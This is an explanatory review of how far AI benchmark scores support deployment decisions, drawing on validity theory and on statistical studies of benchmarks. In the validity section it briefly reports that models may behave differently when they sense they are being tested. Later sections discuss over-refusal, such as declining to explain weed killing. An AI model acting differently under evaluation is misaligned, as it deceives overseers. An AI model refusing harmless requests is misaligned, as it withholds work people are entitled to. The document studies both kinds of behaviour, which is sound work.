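# Validity of AI Benchmark Scores as Measures of Real-World Suitability and Public Acceptability

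## Benchmark scores and the decisions they are used for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a system's answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues) traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a fixed surface from which surveyors measured heights. In computing, benchmarks began as hardware tests that helped buyers choose among a growing range of machines. *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) dates their spread into language technology to the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA funded a shared evaluation of speech-to-text systems.

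Companies, hospitals and governments now consult benchmark scores when they choose, buy and regulate AI systems. The value of many of these systems also depends on whether people can find out why the system gave an answer, whether it harms anyone, and whether it still deserves their trust years later. A test score may not capture these qualities. How far a score can support a decision about such a system is a measurement question that starts with how evaluators produce the score.

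### How a score is made

GPQA-Diamond, a simple case, consists of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each. The evaluator puts each question in a prompt (the text that instructs the model) and sends it to a particular version of a model, usually through a provider (the company that runs the model on its servers). A program then extracts the chosen letter from the reply and compares it with the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

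Evaluators make different choices even on this test. The research group Epoch AI compared four common implementations of it and found differences in the wording of the prompt and in the settings that control randomness in the replies. When it varied these for one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Chance can account for that spread, since the standard error for a score *s* on *n* questions is roughly √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*), which is 3 percentage points for 77% on 198 questions.

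The set-up matters more when the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Software called a scaffold or harness then controls which tools the model can use and what information it retains. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold alone changed the score by up to 11% for one model and 15% for another. The computing resources available to the agent also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on another coding test between the tightest and most generous allowances, with the same model throughout. Anthropic advises treating leads of under 3 points with scepticism unless the set-ups match.

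A much larger gap appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's service. In the standard harness, the model kept only the notes it chose to write down, while the adapted one also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The lower score allows models to be compared under equal conditions, while the higher score is closer to what an OpenAI customer could obtain.

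Evaluators can score multiple-choice answers with an answer key and computer code with a test suite, but they often have a second language model grade free text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to check a sample of these grades against human judgements. It also warns that automation leads evaluators to favour qualities that a machine can easily mark.

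The last step, averaging, also changes what the score means. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a task on each of five independent attempts. It then has a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of succeeding at least once and an 8% chance (0.6⁵) of succeeding all five times. The 99% figure is relevant to a programmer who can test five drafts and keep the best, the 60% figure to a patient who asks once, and the 8% figure to a clinic that needs the same right answer every time.

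### Equal averages, unequal failures

An average score can also obscure which people the errors affect. A clinic might want a system to sort patients' messages by urgency, and have two candidates that each sort 900 of 1,000 test messages correctly. The invented figures below break down the same 1,000 messages by the writer's command of the language and, separately, by urgency.

| Test messages | Number | System A correct | System B correct |
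|---|---|---|---|
| From fluent writers | 800 | 720 (90%) | 768 (96%) |
| From second-language writers | 200 | 180 (90%) | 132 (66%) |
| Emergencies | 50 | 30 (60%) | 48 (96%) |
| Routine matters | 950 | 870 (92%) | 852 (90%) |
| All messages | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

System B mishandles a third of the messages from second-language writers. In a district where they send half the messages, its accuracy would fall to about 81% if its error rates for the two groups stayed the same, while System A would stay at 90%. But System A misses 20 of the 50 emergencies. The clinic cannot choose sensibly from the shared 90% score alone. It also needs to know its own patients and decide which errors are most important to avoid.

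### Decisions that rest on scores

A benchmark score directly supports only the narrow claim that one version of a model, in one set-up, correctly answered a given share of the test items. A decision depends on a deployment claim, such as "this system is fit to advise patients in this clinic", which covers people, tasks and consequences that were not in the test.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards agency NIST expects good evaluation practice to inform procurement, but adds that benchmark tests cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. Most of the 19 practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed could rule out a model because of a low score, but did not necessarily deploy one because of a high score. Those working on products and policy often built their own tests. The sample is small and entirely from the United States, so it shows how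 some careful users reason but not how common this approach is.

A developer deciding whether to release a model must judge how it will behave with everyone who may use it, including people who mean to misuse it. A good result on a list of harmful requests is evidence of how the model handles those requests, but it does not establish whether the model will also resist a patient attacker who rewords them.

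Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators are to evaluate with tools "including indicators and benchmarks". Developers of such models have further obligations. Recital 111 adds that the benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk. A proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combines scores from several existing benchmarks into a simpler measure of capability. Such a measure may well identify the most capable models, but its link to risk needs separate evidence because harm also depends on who has access to a model and what they do with it.

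Public claims can go furthest beyond what a benchmark tests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" and cited near-perfect scores on several benchmarks. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that the company had declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9% result. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the benchmark's games have closed rules and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

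### Qualities a decision may depend on

Suitability is how well a system serves a given purpose for given people in a given setting. A model that does very well on medical exam questions would still be unsuitable for a rural clinic if it needed an internet connection and the clinic's failed every afternoon. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which met the expectations raised by their measured accuracy.

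Safety is the degree to which using a system avoids harm to its users and others. Explainability is the degree to which people can learn enough about why a system gave an output to check or contest it. A system can have one without the other, and accuracy guarantees neither. For example, a bank could refuse loans by a simple rule that every applicant understands but that pushes creditworthy borrowers towards lenders with ruinous terms. A more accurate model might do less harm overall without giving refused applicants reasons they could contest.

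Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. Suppose nurses check a dosing assistant for a year, find its advice for adults right every time, and stop checking. If the assistant miscalculates doses for infants, they are trusting an unsafe system. People also sometimes avoid a sound tool because an earlier version worked poorly. Appropriate reliance is therefore a better aim than more trust. It means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

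Public acceptability concerns whether the people affected by a system judge its use justified. Suppose a city allocates social housing using a model that agrees with experienced officers in 98 of 100 cases. Tenants may still reject it because they believe a person should answer for such decisions. They may also keep applying because they have no other way to get a flat, so measuring satisfaction by usage would wrongly count them as satisfied.

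### Kinds of validity

Specialists in psychological and educational testing have long studied when a score justifies a claim, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. Their general term is validity, the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is said to measure. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of online puzzle games that tell fast players they are smarter than 95% of chief executives. Speed at sudoku is a poor measure of intelligence, even if the game times it precisely.

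A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests meant to measure the same quality, and discriminant validity if they agree less with those of tests meant to measure different qualities. For example, two tests of safe medical advice should rank ten systems in much the same order. If one of them instead ranks the systems as a general-knowledge quiz does, it may be measuring knowledge rather than safety.

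Predictive validity is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome that matters. A driving test has predictive validity if people who do well on it later have fewer crashes. For the clinic above, the outcome might be the number of emergencies its staff reach too late over the following year.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places, times or versions of the system. A score from typed English questions may not carry over to voice messages in Portuguese, or to a version of the model that the supplier installs later. Test awareness, a model's stated or inferred recognition that it is being evaluated, is a further difficulty specific to AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that models may behave differently when they pick up cues that they are being tested, and that a model may be aware of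 a test even if it does not say so.

A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares two claims about a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The first, that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, is a modest inference. The second, that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, is a far larger one, and the Olympiad score gives it much weaker support.

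### How high the scores have risen

By late 2026 the leading systems scored near the maximum on many well-known tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on ARC-AGI-3 of 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. Part of that rise came from the harness, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 still reached 70.3% with the standard harness.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the differences between their scores are too small to distinguish from chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means the top models are indistinguishable. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the study classes as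 high.

That count depends on a technical choice. To stop very large tests from dominating, the researchers replace the number of items with its square root. If the first model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on a test of 10,000 items, their formula treats it as a test of 100 items and gives an index of about 0.78, or high saturation. With the full 10,000 items, the index is practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues report that the ranking of benchmarks barely changes between the two methods, but only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same category, so the ranking is more reliable than the count of 29.

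Saturation can be good news, if the test was valid and the models have mastered the task. It can also mean that the test can no longer detect the remaining differences between models. In both cases, the score no longer separates the leading candidates, so a buyer has to rely on other evidence to choose between them.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Validity theory | Which steps lead from a score to a deployment claim, and what would support each one? |
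| Statistical studies of scores | Do the scores measure distinct qualities, and how precisely? |
| Experiments with users | Do people achieve more with a higher-scoring system? |
| Experiments on explanations | Do explanations help people to catch errors and contest decisions? |
| Audits, incident reports and monitoring | What goes wrong once a system is in use? |
| Surveys; choice experiments, in which people choose between systems whose features vary at random; citizens' juries, in which a small group of the public hears experts for several days, deliberates and votes | Which uses do the people affected judge justified, and on what conditions? |
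| Studies over months and years | Does trust last, and does it follow changes in the system's trustworthiness? |

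## Validity theory and the steps from a score to a decision

Schools and employers relied on test scores long before anyone tested a language model, and psychologists had to work out when those scores justified a decision. From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the committee's main new idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* and argued that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". In one of their examples, a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer has no interest in whether workers can manipulate blocks. The same score could be useless for predicting something else.

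Cronbach and Meehl argue that if coaching improves pupils' intellectual performance at school as well as their test scores, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. If only the scores improve, the test is a poor measure. An AI developer who trains a model on questions like those in a benchmark is coaching it, so the higher score means little unless the model also gets better at the work the benchmark represents. Cronbach and Meehl would require evidence that a test is valid before users base final decisions on its scores. Until then, users could treat the scores as suggestions to confirm by other means.

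Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways a score can mislead. The test may be too narrow and miss important parts of the quality it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation), or the scores may partly reflect something else (construct-irrelevant variance). A science exam in difficult English underrates pupils who read poorly, while a reading test overrates pupils who already know the passage. Likewise, a benchmark underrates a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format, and overrates one that was trained on its questions.

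A test can measure something well and still be a poor basis for a decision. Messick (1979), in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, treated the quality of a measure as a scientific question and the appropriateness of its use as an ethical question that depends on social consequences. He later included both under validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that the word then covers two incompatible concerns. This disagreement over terms matters little to a buyer of AI systems, because on either view, evidence that a benchmark measures medical knowledge does not by itself justify using a high-scoring model in a clinic.

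Kane (2013) developed the argument-based view of validity in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. Under this view, people who want to use a score first state every inference between the score and their conclusion, along with the assumptions behind each inference. They then look for evidence for and against those assumptions. Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge. One failed span can make the whole bridge unusable, so it makes sense to check the weakest inference first.

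### The chain from a score to a justified use

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) adapts Kane's approach to machine learning. The table below extends the paper's list of inferences to the clinic choosing a system to sort patients' messages.

| Inference | Assumption it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to performance on similar items | The test items are a large random sample, and the developer did not fit the model to them | The test messages were in the training data |
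| From similar items to the named ability, judging urgency | The items cover the ability, and the scoring rewards little else | Every emergency in the test contains the word "urgent" |
| From the ability to performance in the clinic | The clinic's patients, messages and software do not differ from the test in ways that matter | Many patients send voice messages in another language |
| From performance to benefit for people | Staff act on the output, and patients do better than they would without it | Nurses were already spotting the same emergencies |
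| From benefit to justified use | The benefits outweigh the harms and costs, the distribution is fair, and the people affected can accept the terms | Some groups of patients now wait longer |

Standard statistical theory covers the first inference. If ℓᵢ is a model's error on item *i*, its average error on a test of *n* items is (1/*n*)Σℓᵢ. As *n* grows, this average approaches the model's expected error on new items from the same population, provided that the test items are independent draws from that population and the model is independent of them. Adding items makes the estimate more precise for that population only.

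ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling photographs, shows what can go wrong with the second inference. Its best-known scoring rule gives a model credit if the official label is among its five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model can get full credit for a picture of a miniature schnauzer even if its other four guesses include a tiger and a shovel. A model that instead names two closely related breeds and some objects in the street behind the dog gets no credit. About a fifth of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, so the rule affects more than a few pictures.

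The fourth inference needs a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a school-readiness test correctly predicts which children will struggle in their first year. Delaying entry for the low scorers is justified only if they do better than they would have without the delay. Similarly, the clinic needs to know whether the system improves care, and even an accurate system will not improve care if staff ignore it.

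Freiesleben and Zezulka take three conditions from Kane for the last inference. The decision rule should reflect the value of the possible outcomes, treat relevant groups fairly and, compared with other rules, have no undesirable effects on the wider system. Standardised tests, for instance, can change what schools teach.

Direct evidence can sometimes replace several of these steps. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that if scores on Olympiad problems reliably predict scores in college linear algebra, people can use them for that prediction even if nobody agrees on what "mathematical reasoning" is. The clinic could look at whether systems with higher benchmark scores miss fewer emergencies in clinics that already use them. If the relationship were strong, the clinic would not need to settle whether the benchmark measures judgement, but the clinic would still have to resemble the ones in the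 study. Cronbach and Meehl noted that practitioners often have to make predictions about new situations, which is why they fall back on general constructs such as anxiety or intelligence.

### From psychology to AI benchmarks

Salaudeen and colleagues list a 2019 paper by Jacobs and Wallach among the works that showed AI needed a theory of validity. They say this literature mostly concerns how to design good measurements of well-defined concepts. Wallach and a larger group later distinguished stating precisely what a broad concept means from choosing indicators for it, two tasks that AI evaluators tend to treat as one. A team testing for "safe medical advice" might define it as telling patients to seek urgent care whenever a panel of doctors would. Other people need such a definition before they can dispute it, or accept it and check whether the test messages fit it.

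In 2021, Raji and co-authors objected to researchers presenting benchmarks as tests of general ability. As Freiesleben and Zezulka summarise the argument, a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task. Translating German contracts into English could qualify, because experts can say which contracts a fair sample should include. Nobody can say what a fair sample of "language understanding" should include, yet researchers used collections of language tasks such as SuperGLUE as general-purpose tests of it.

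Freiesleben and Zezulka are more hopeful about tests of broad capabilities, because people choosing a general-purpose model need information that applies to many tasks and cannot test all of them. But for such a test to be valid, Freiesleben and Zezulka want a theory of how the capability relates to other capabilities, and test items that represent the behaviour the theory predicts. Psychologists call this kind of theory a nomological network, a set of laws that connect abstract qualities with one another and with observable things. Salaudeen and colleagues note that AI research generally has no such theory. The objection by Raji and co-authors therefore still applies to most claims about "reasoning" or "intelligence", although the same scores may support narrower claims.

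### Broad claims need more evidence

Salaudeen and colleagues compare three claims that people might base on a high score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim is that the model can answer such questions. To support it, an evaluator mainly has to show that the questions cover the three sciences well and that the result holds on other sets of questions. Experts wrote GPQA's questions, which helps, but their choice of topics may have left gaps.

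The second claim is that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general. To support this claim, the evaluator also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict results on other examinations. The paper that introduced GPQA compared models with human experts but, as Salaudeen and colleagues observe, did not test whether the scores predict such results. The broadest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason. The evaluator would have to show that the score agrees with other measures of reasoning and does not simply reflect memorised science, and the GPQA paper showed neither.

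The same trade-off applies to low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades, from surveys of their families since birth. On a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka reject the conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable, a possibility some researchers had raised, because the survey covered only 4,242 families, had nearly 13,000 variables and missed relevant facts. One child's unexpectedly good grades, for example, were traced in later interviews to a strong support network outside the immediate family. The challenge supports the narrower claim that predictions from the data usually available are likely to be poor. That claim is enough reason for an agency to be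 cautious about using such predictions to allocate help.

Broad claims are fragile because each extra assumption they require is one more that evidence might contradict. If a claim rests on five independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This figure is only illustrative, because real assumptions are seldom independent and a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it fails.

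How much doubt is tolerable depends on what could go wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues would require independent replication before anyone relied on a model's reasoning for medical triage, but much less evidence for a puzzle game. They expect the same claim, with the same evidence, to justify using a model in one setting but not in another.

### A formal test of whether evidence is sufficient

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) defines when benchmark evidence is sufficient for a decision. Let *E*(*s*) be the evidence about a system *s*, and *D*(*s*) the right decision about it. The evidence is sufficient if and only if some rule φ gives *D*(*s*) = φ(*E*(*s*)) for every system under consideration.

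If such a rule exists, any two systems with the same evidence must receive the same decision. Conversely, if all systems with the same evidence need the same decision, the rule can assign that decision to that evidence. So one pair of systems with the same evidence but different right decisions is enough to prove the evidence insufficient.

Suppose our clinic should approve a system only if it correctly sorts at least 95% of emergencies and at least 85% of messages from second-language writers. Systems A and B each sorted 90% of all test messages correctly, but their errors affected different patients. A third system, C, also sorted 90% correctly.

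| System | All messages | Emergencies | Second-language writers | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 90% | Reject |
| B | 90% | 96% | 66% | Reject |
| C | 90% | 96% | 90% | Approve |

The overall score is insufficient because B and C have equal scores, but the clinic should reject one and approve the other. Adding the emergency figures settles the decision about A but leaves B and C tied. Adding the figures for second-language writers settles all three decisions. The share of systems with a settled decision therefore rises from none to a third, then to all. Mansouri and Arai plot this share against the cost of the extra evidence and call the result a completion curve.

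More analysis of the overall score would not have helped. Any statistic *T* calculated from *E* alone is a function of *E*, so if *T* determined the decision, *E* would already have done so. A confidence interval around the 90%, a league-table position or any other reworking of the same number therefore cannot settle the decision. The clinic has to obtain new information or justify an additional assumption.

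The test is very strict, since a single exception among a thousand otherwise identical cases makes the evidence insufficient, even if a decision-maker would accept that error rate. Mansouri and Arai therefore offer a second version that accounts for how serious mistakes are. The test can also be too easy to pass. If every system has a slightly different score, no two share the same evidence, and the condition holds trivially. They avoid this by treating nearby scores as equal, but the results then depend on what counts as nearby. In one materials dataset, the evidence settled none of the cases when they divided the scores into 20 bands, but 27% when they compared each material with its ten nearest neighbours.

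### Results on chemistry and materials data

Mansouri and Arai's main trials used chemistry and materials data, so the decisions were about compounds and materials rather than which AI system to deploy. In the trial using Tox21, a collection of laboratory toxicity tests, they took each compound's results on seven tests as the benchmark evidence and let the decision depend on another test, which measures a cell stress response involving the protein p53. They used half of the compounds to learn what each pattern of results implied and the other half to check the decisions, and repeated this for 100 random splits.

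Using the majority result for each pattern led to false decisions on 1.19% of compounds. The researchers then tried a more cautious rule, deciding from the benchmark evidence only if at least 50 compounds had the same pattern and all of them had the same p53 result. For every other compound, they looked up the p53 result itself, which simulated running the test in a laboratory. False decisions fell to 0.027%.

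The second trial used JARVIS, a collection of materials data. The evidence was a model's prediction of a material's formation energy, and the decision depended on the material's band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity. The cautious approach reduced false decisions from 20.3% to 0.128%.

Direct measurement explains most of both improvements. The benchmark evidence settled only 0.66% of the compounds and 2.46% of the materials, and the researchers sent the rest for measurement. The few remaining errors came from cases decided without measurement. In Tox21 these errors made up 0.027% of all compounds, which suggests that the cautious rule was wrong about roughly 4% of the compounds it decided. That is worse than the majority rule's 1.19% across all compounds. The same calculation for JARVIS gives about 5%, much better than the majority rule's 20.3%. The cautious rule thus picked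 out safer cases in JARVIS but apparently not in Tox21. Fifty agreeing examples are weak protection, since by Mansouri and Arai's own calculation they rule out only exception rates above 5.8%.

Measuring nearly everything is also expensive. In JARVIS, it was worthwhile only if one measurement cost less than 20.7% as much as a false decision. In Tox21, the threshold was 1.18%.

Choosing the right extra measurement can reduce the amount of testing needed. In another trial, on 187 materials, adding a second method of calculating the band gap settled 72.0% of the cases, with false decisions on 0.54% of all the materials. Its results had a correlation of 0.98 with the quantity the decision depended on. Adding a measurement that resembled the original benchmark instead settled 15.1% of the cases, with false decisions on 3.69% of all the materials. For the clinic, the equivalent of the more useful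 measurement would be a trial on its own patients' messages rather than another medical exam.

The logical result applies to AI systems as well as to compounds, but these percentages do not. Mansouri and Arai came closest to a deployment decision about AI in a small check of eight programs that read handwritten digits. A program's performance on a clean image typically did not settle, in 22.7% of cases, whether it would also read blurred, noisy or partly hidden versions correctly.

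### Why flawed benchmarks still drove progress

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable and has studied why they drove progress anyway. ImageNet is the standard example. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals on this benchmark by about 11 percentage points, which convinced many researchers that such networks worked. They then adopted other techniques largely because these improved ImageNet scores, and the best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. This fits the account in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) of a field that advanced more by experiment and measured performance than by theory.

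When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Another group tested 16 ImageNet models on other sets of pictures and found almost the same ranking. Hardt and Salaudeen built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset, and trained six well-known types of model on it from scratch. The newer types improved on the older ones by similar amounts on both datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who review these studies, agree with Hardt and Salaudeen that stable rankings are enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress.

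This is good evidence that a benchmark can mismeasure performance and still show which method is better. Researchers need to know little else when they decide which technique to develop further. DARPA had a similar need in the 1980s, when it wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress.

A deployment decision usually also depends on whether the best system is good enough. Suppose two systems for reading X-rays score 95% and 92% on a benchmark, but 82% and 79% on a hospital's own images. The ranking is the same in both cases, but if the hospital needs 90% on its own images, it should buy neither system, even though both scored above 90% on the benchmark.

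The ImageNet studies also compare rankings on the same kind of task, labelling pictures, so they do not show that the model that labels best is the safest or the easiest to contest. In JARVIS, the model that best predicted formation energy was not the best choice for decisions about the band gap in any of the 50 splits. Mansouri and Arai produced a more extreme case with simulated data. The model with the lowest benchmark error provided enough information to settle the decision for only 6 of its top 100 candidates, while a model with a higher error did so for all 100 because its measurements covered what the decision depended on.

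Close rankings may be unstable even on the original task. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data from the Fragile Families Challenge, the model that best predicted school grades changed more than half the time. This instability matters little for tracking progress over a decade, but a buyer choosing between two leading products may be relying on a similarly small difference in scores.

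Rankings are still useful for shortlisting systems when the benchmark task is close to the real one and the gaps between scores are large. Researchers can correlate scores across benchmarks to begin to test whether a ranking for accuracy also holds for safety or some other quality.

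## Statistical studies of benchmark scores

Researchers can test part of the argument for a benchmark score's validity without recruiting users. They can examine how benchmark makers chose their items, compare the scores of many models on many tests, and check which uses of AI the items represent. Most of this work concerns construct validity.

### How researchers design benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow down 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, then had 29 experts read the remaining papers. For each benchmark, an expert recorded the quality its makers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring rule and the claims they based on the results.

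| What the makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose items at least partly because they were easy to obtain | 27.0% |
| Reported uncertainty or ran statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

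Defining a quality does not always determine what a benchmark for it should contain. Of the definitions the experts found, 47.8% were of contested qualities such as harmlessness, so two teams could build very different tests for the same quality.

Building a benchmark from easily obtained items can also distort its scores. AIME, a mathematics competition that many AI developers use as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on such problems would not predict how it handles larger numbers. A firm that wanted a model to check invoices would need to test its arithmetic on larger numbers separately.

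The review makes eight recommendations: that benchmark makers define the quality being measured, keep unrelated skills out of the score, choose representative items, disclose the weaknesses of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the link between the test and real applications. Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, which they consider a generally valid test of the subject. But the problems also require reading comprehension, and GSM8K's makers did not analyse the models' errors, so it is less clear how well a score measures logical reasoning in general.

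These percentages are approximate. Two experts independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, they would give the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 76% of the time. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that developers cite when they launch a model.

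A poorly designed test may still rank models correctly, as ImageNet did. Researchers also need to look at the scores to find out whether benchmarks measure what their makers intended.

### Agreement between tests with the same label

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They labelled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured, such as "reasoning", "bias" or "refusal" (declining harmful requests). To check convergent and discriminant validity, they compared the models' rankings across benchmarks. The rankings should agree more closely between benchmarks with the same label than between those with different labels.

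The researchers first removed eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. In four of them, the best model was barely ahead of the median model. In the other four, the ranking depended on whether models followed the required answer format. The instructions for one of these, bAbI, were to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled questions had two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route through a building. A model that followed the instructions got these questions wrong, and 47 of the 53 models scored zero on all 52.

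For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between every pair. If *dᵢ* is the difference between model *i*'s positions on two tests, and no models are tied, the correlation for *n* models is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*dᵢ*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

A Spearman rank correlation (ρ) of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they have no overall relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For example, if five models finish 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on one test and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on another, four of them move by one place. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

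The average correlation between tests with the same label was 0.29 higher for capability tests than for safety tests. Many correlations among tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection were close to zero or negative. A buyer who picks the model with the best score on one bias test could therefore get a model that performs poorly on another.

Except for summarisation tests, capability tests with different labels agreed with each other as closely as tests with the same label did. Models ranked in much the same order on a reasoning test as on a knowledge test, so the separate labels add little information about which model to choose.

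### A check on individual answers

Averages can hide differences in which questions a model answers correctly, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers with item response theory. This method from educational testing estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In the version they used, the probability that model *m* answers item *i* correctly is

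*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θₘ − *bᵢ*))),

where θₘ is the model's ability and *bᵢ* is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is 2 units higher has an 88% chance.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers set aside a fifth of the answers and fitted the formula to the rest twice, first with a single ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. They then compared how well the two versions predicted the remaining answers. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the formula gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate abilities improve the predictions, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

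| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| A reasoning test and a knowledge test | 0.011 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| A refusal test and an over-refusal test | 0.062 |

Modeling separate abilities improved prediction no more for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests, which supports the result from the rankings. The average gain in AUC was 0.012 for capability tests with the same label and 0.032 for safety tests with the same label. All of these gains are small on a scale that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, but the pattern is consistent.

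The largest gain involved over-refusal, or declining harmless requests. A model might refuse to explain how to kill weeds because the question contains the word "kill". Models that did well on refusal tests tended to do badly on over-refusal tests, with an average correlation of −0.42. Here the labels clearly distinguish two qualities, and a clinic would need both scores, because a model that never gives dangerous advice only because it refuses to discuss medicines would be of little use to patients.

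### Safety scores and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found, according to Desai and colleagues, that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only making a model more capable.

Desai and colleagues found a related pattern for tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour. In absolute value, these tests' correlations with capability tests were on average 0.04 higher than their correlations with tests of other safety qualities. Such a small difference is weak evidence that the tests measure capability instead of safety, but the result does show that they are hard to separate from capability.

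More capable models tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests. One of these tests, WMDP, asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons, so a more knowledgeable model looks more dangerous. However, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions in the study. Readers cannot tell from its score alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or declines to share it. If it has the knowledge, an attacker might persuade it to answer.

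Desai and colleagues caution against treating weak agreement among safety tests as proof of bad design, because safety may have many dimensions. They compare safety tests to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not correlate but all belong in the assessment. A benchmark for leaking personal data and one for insulting users could likewise both be good tests of safety and rank models differently. That explanation is less convincing for two tests intended to measure the same narrow behaviour. In either case, a buyer may not be able to judge the particular harm they are worried about from a single "safety score".

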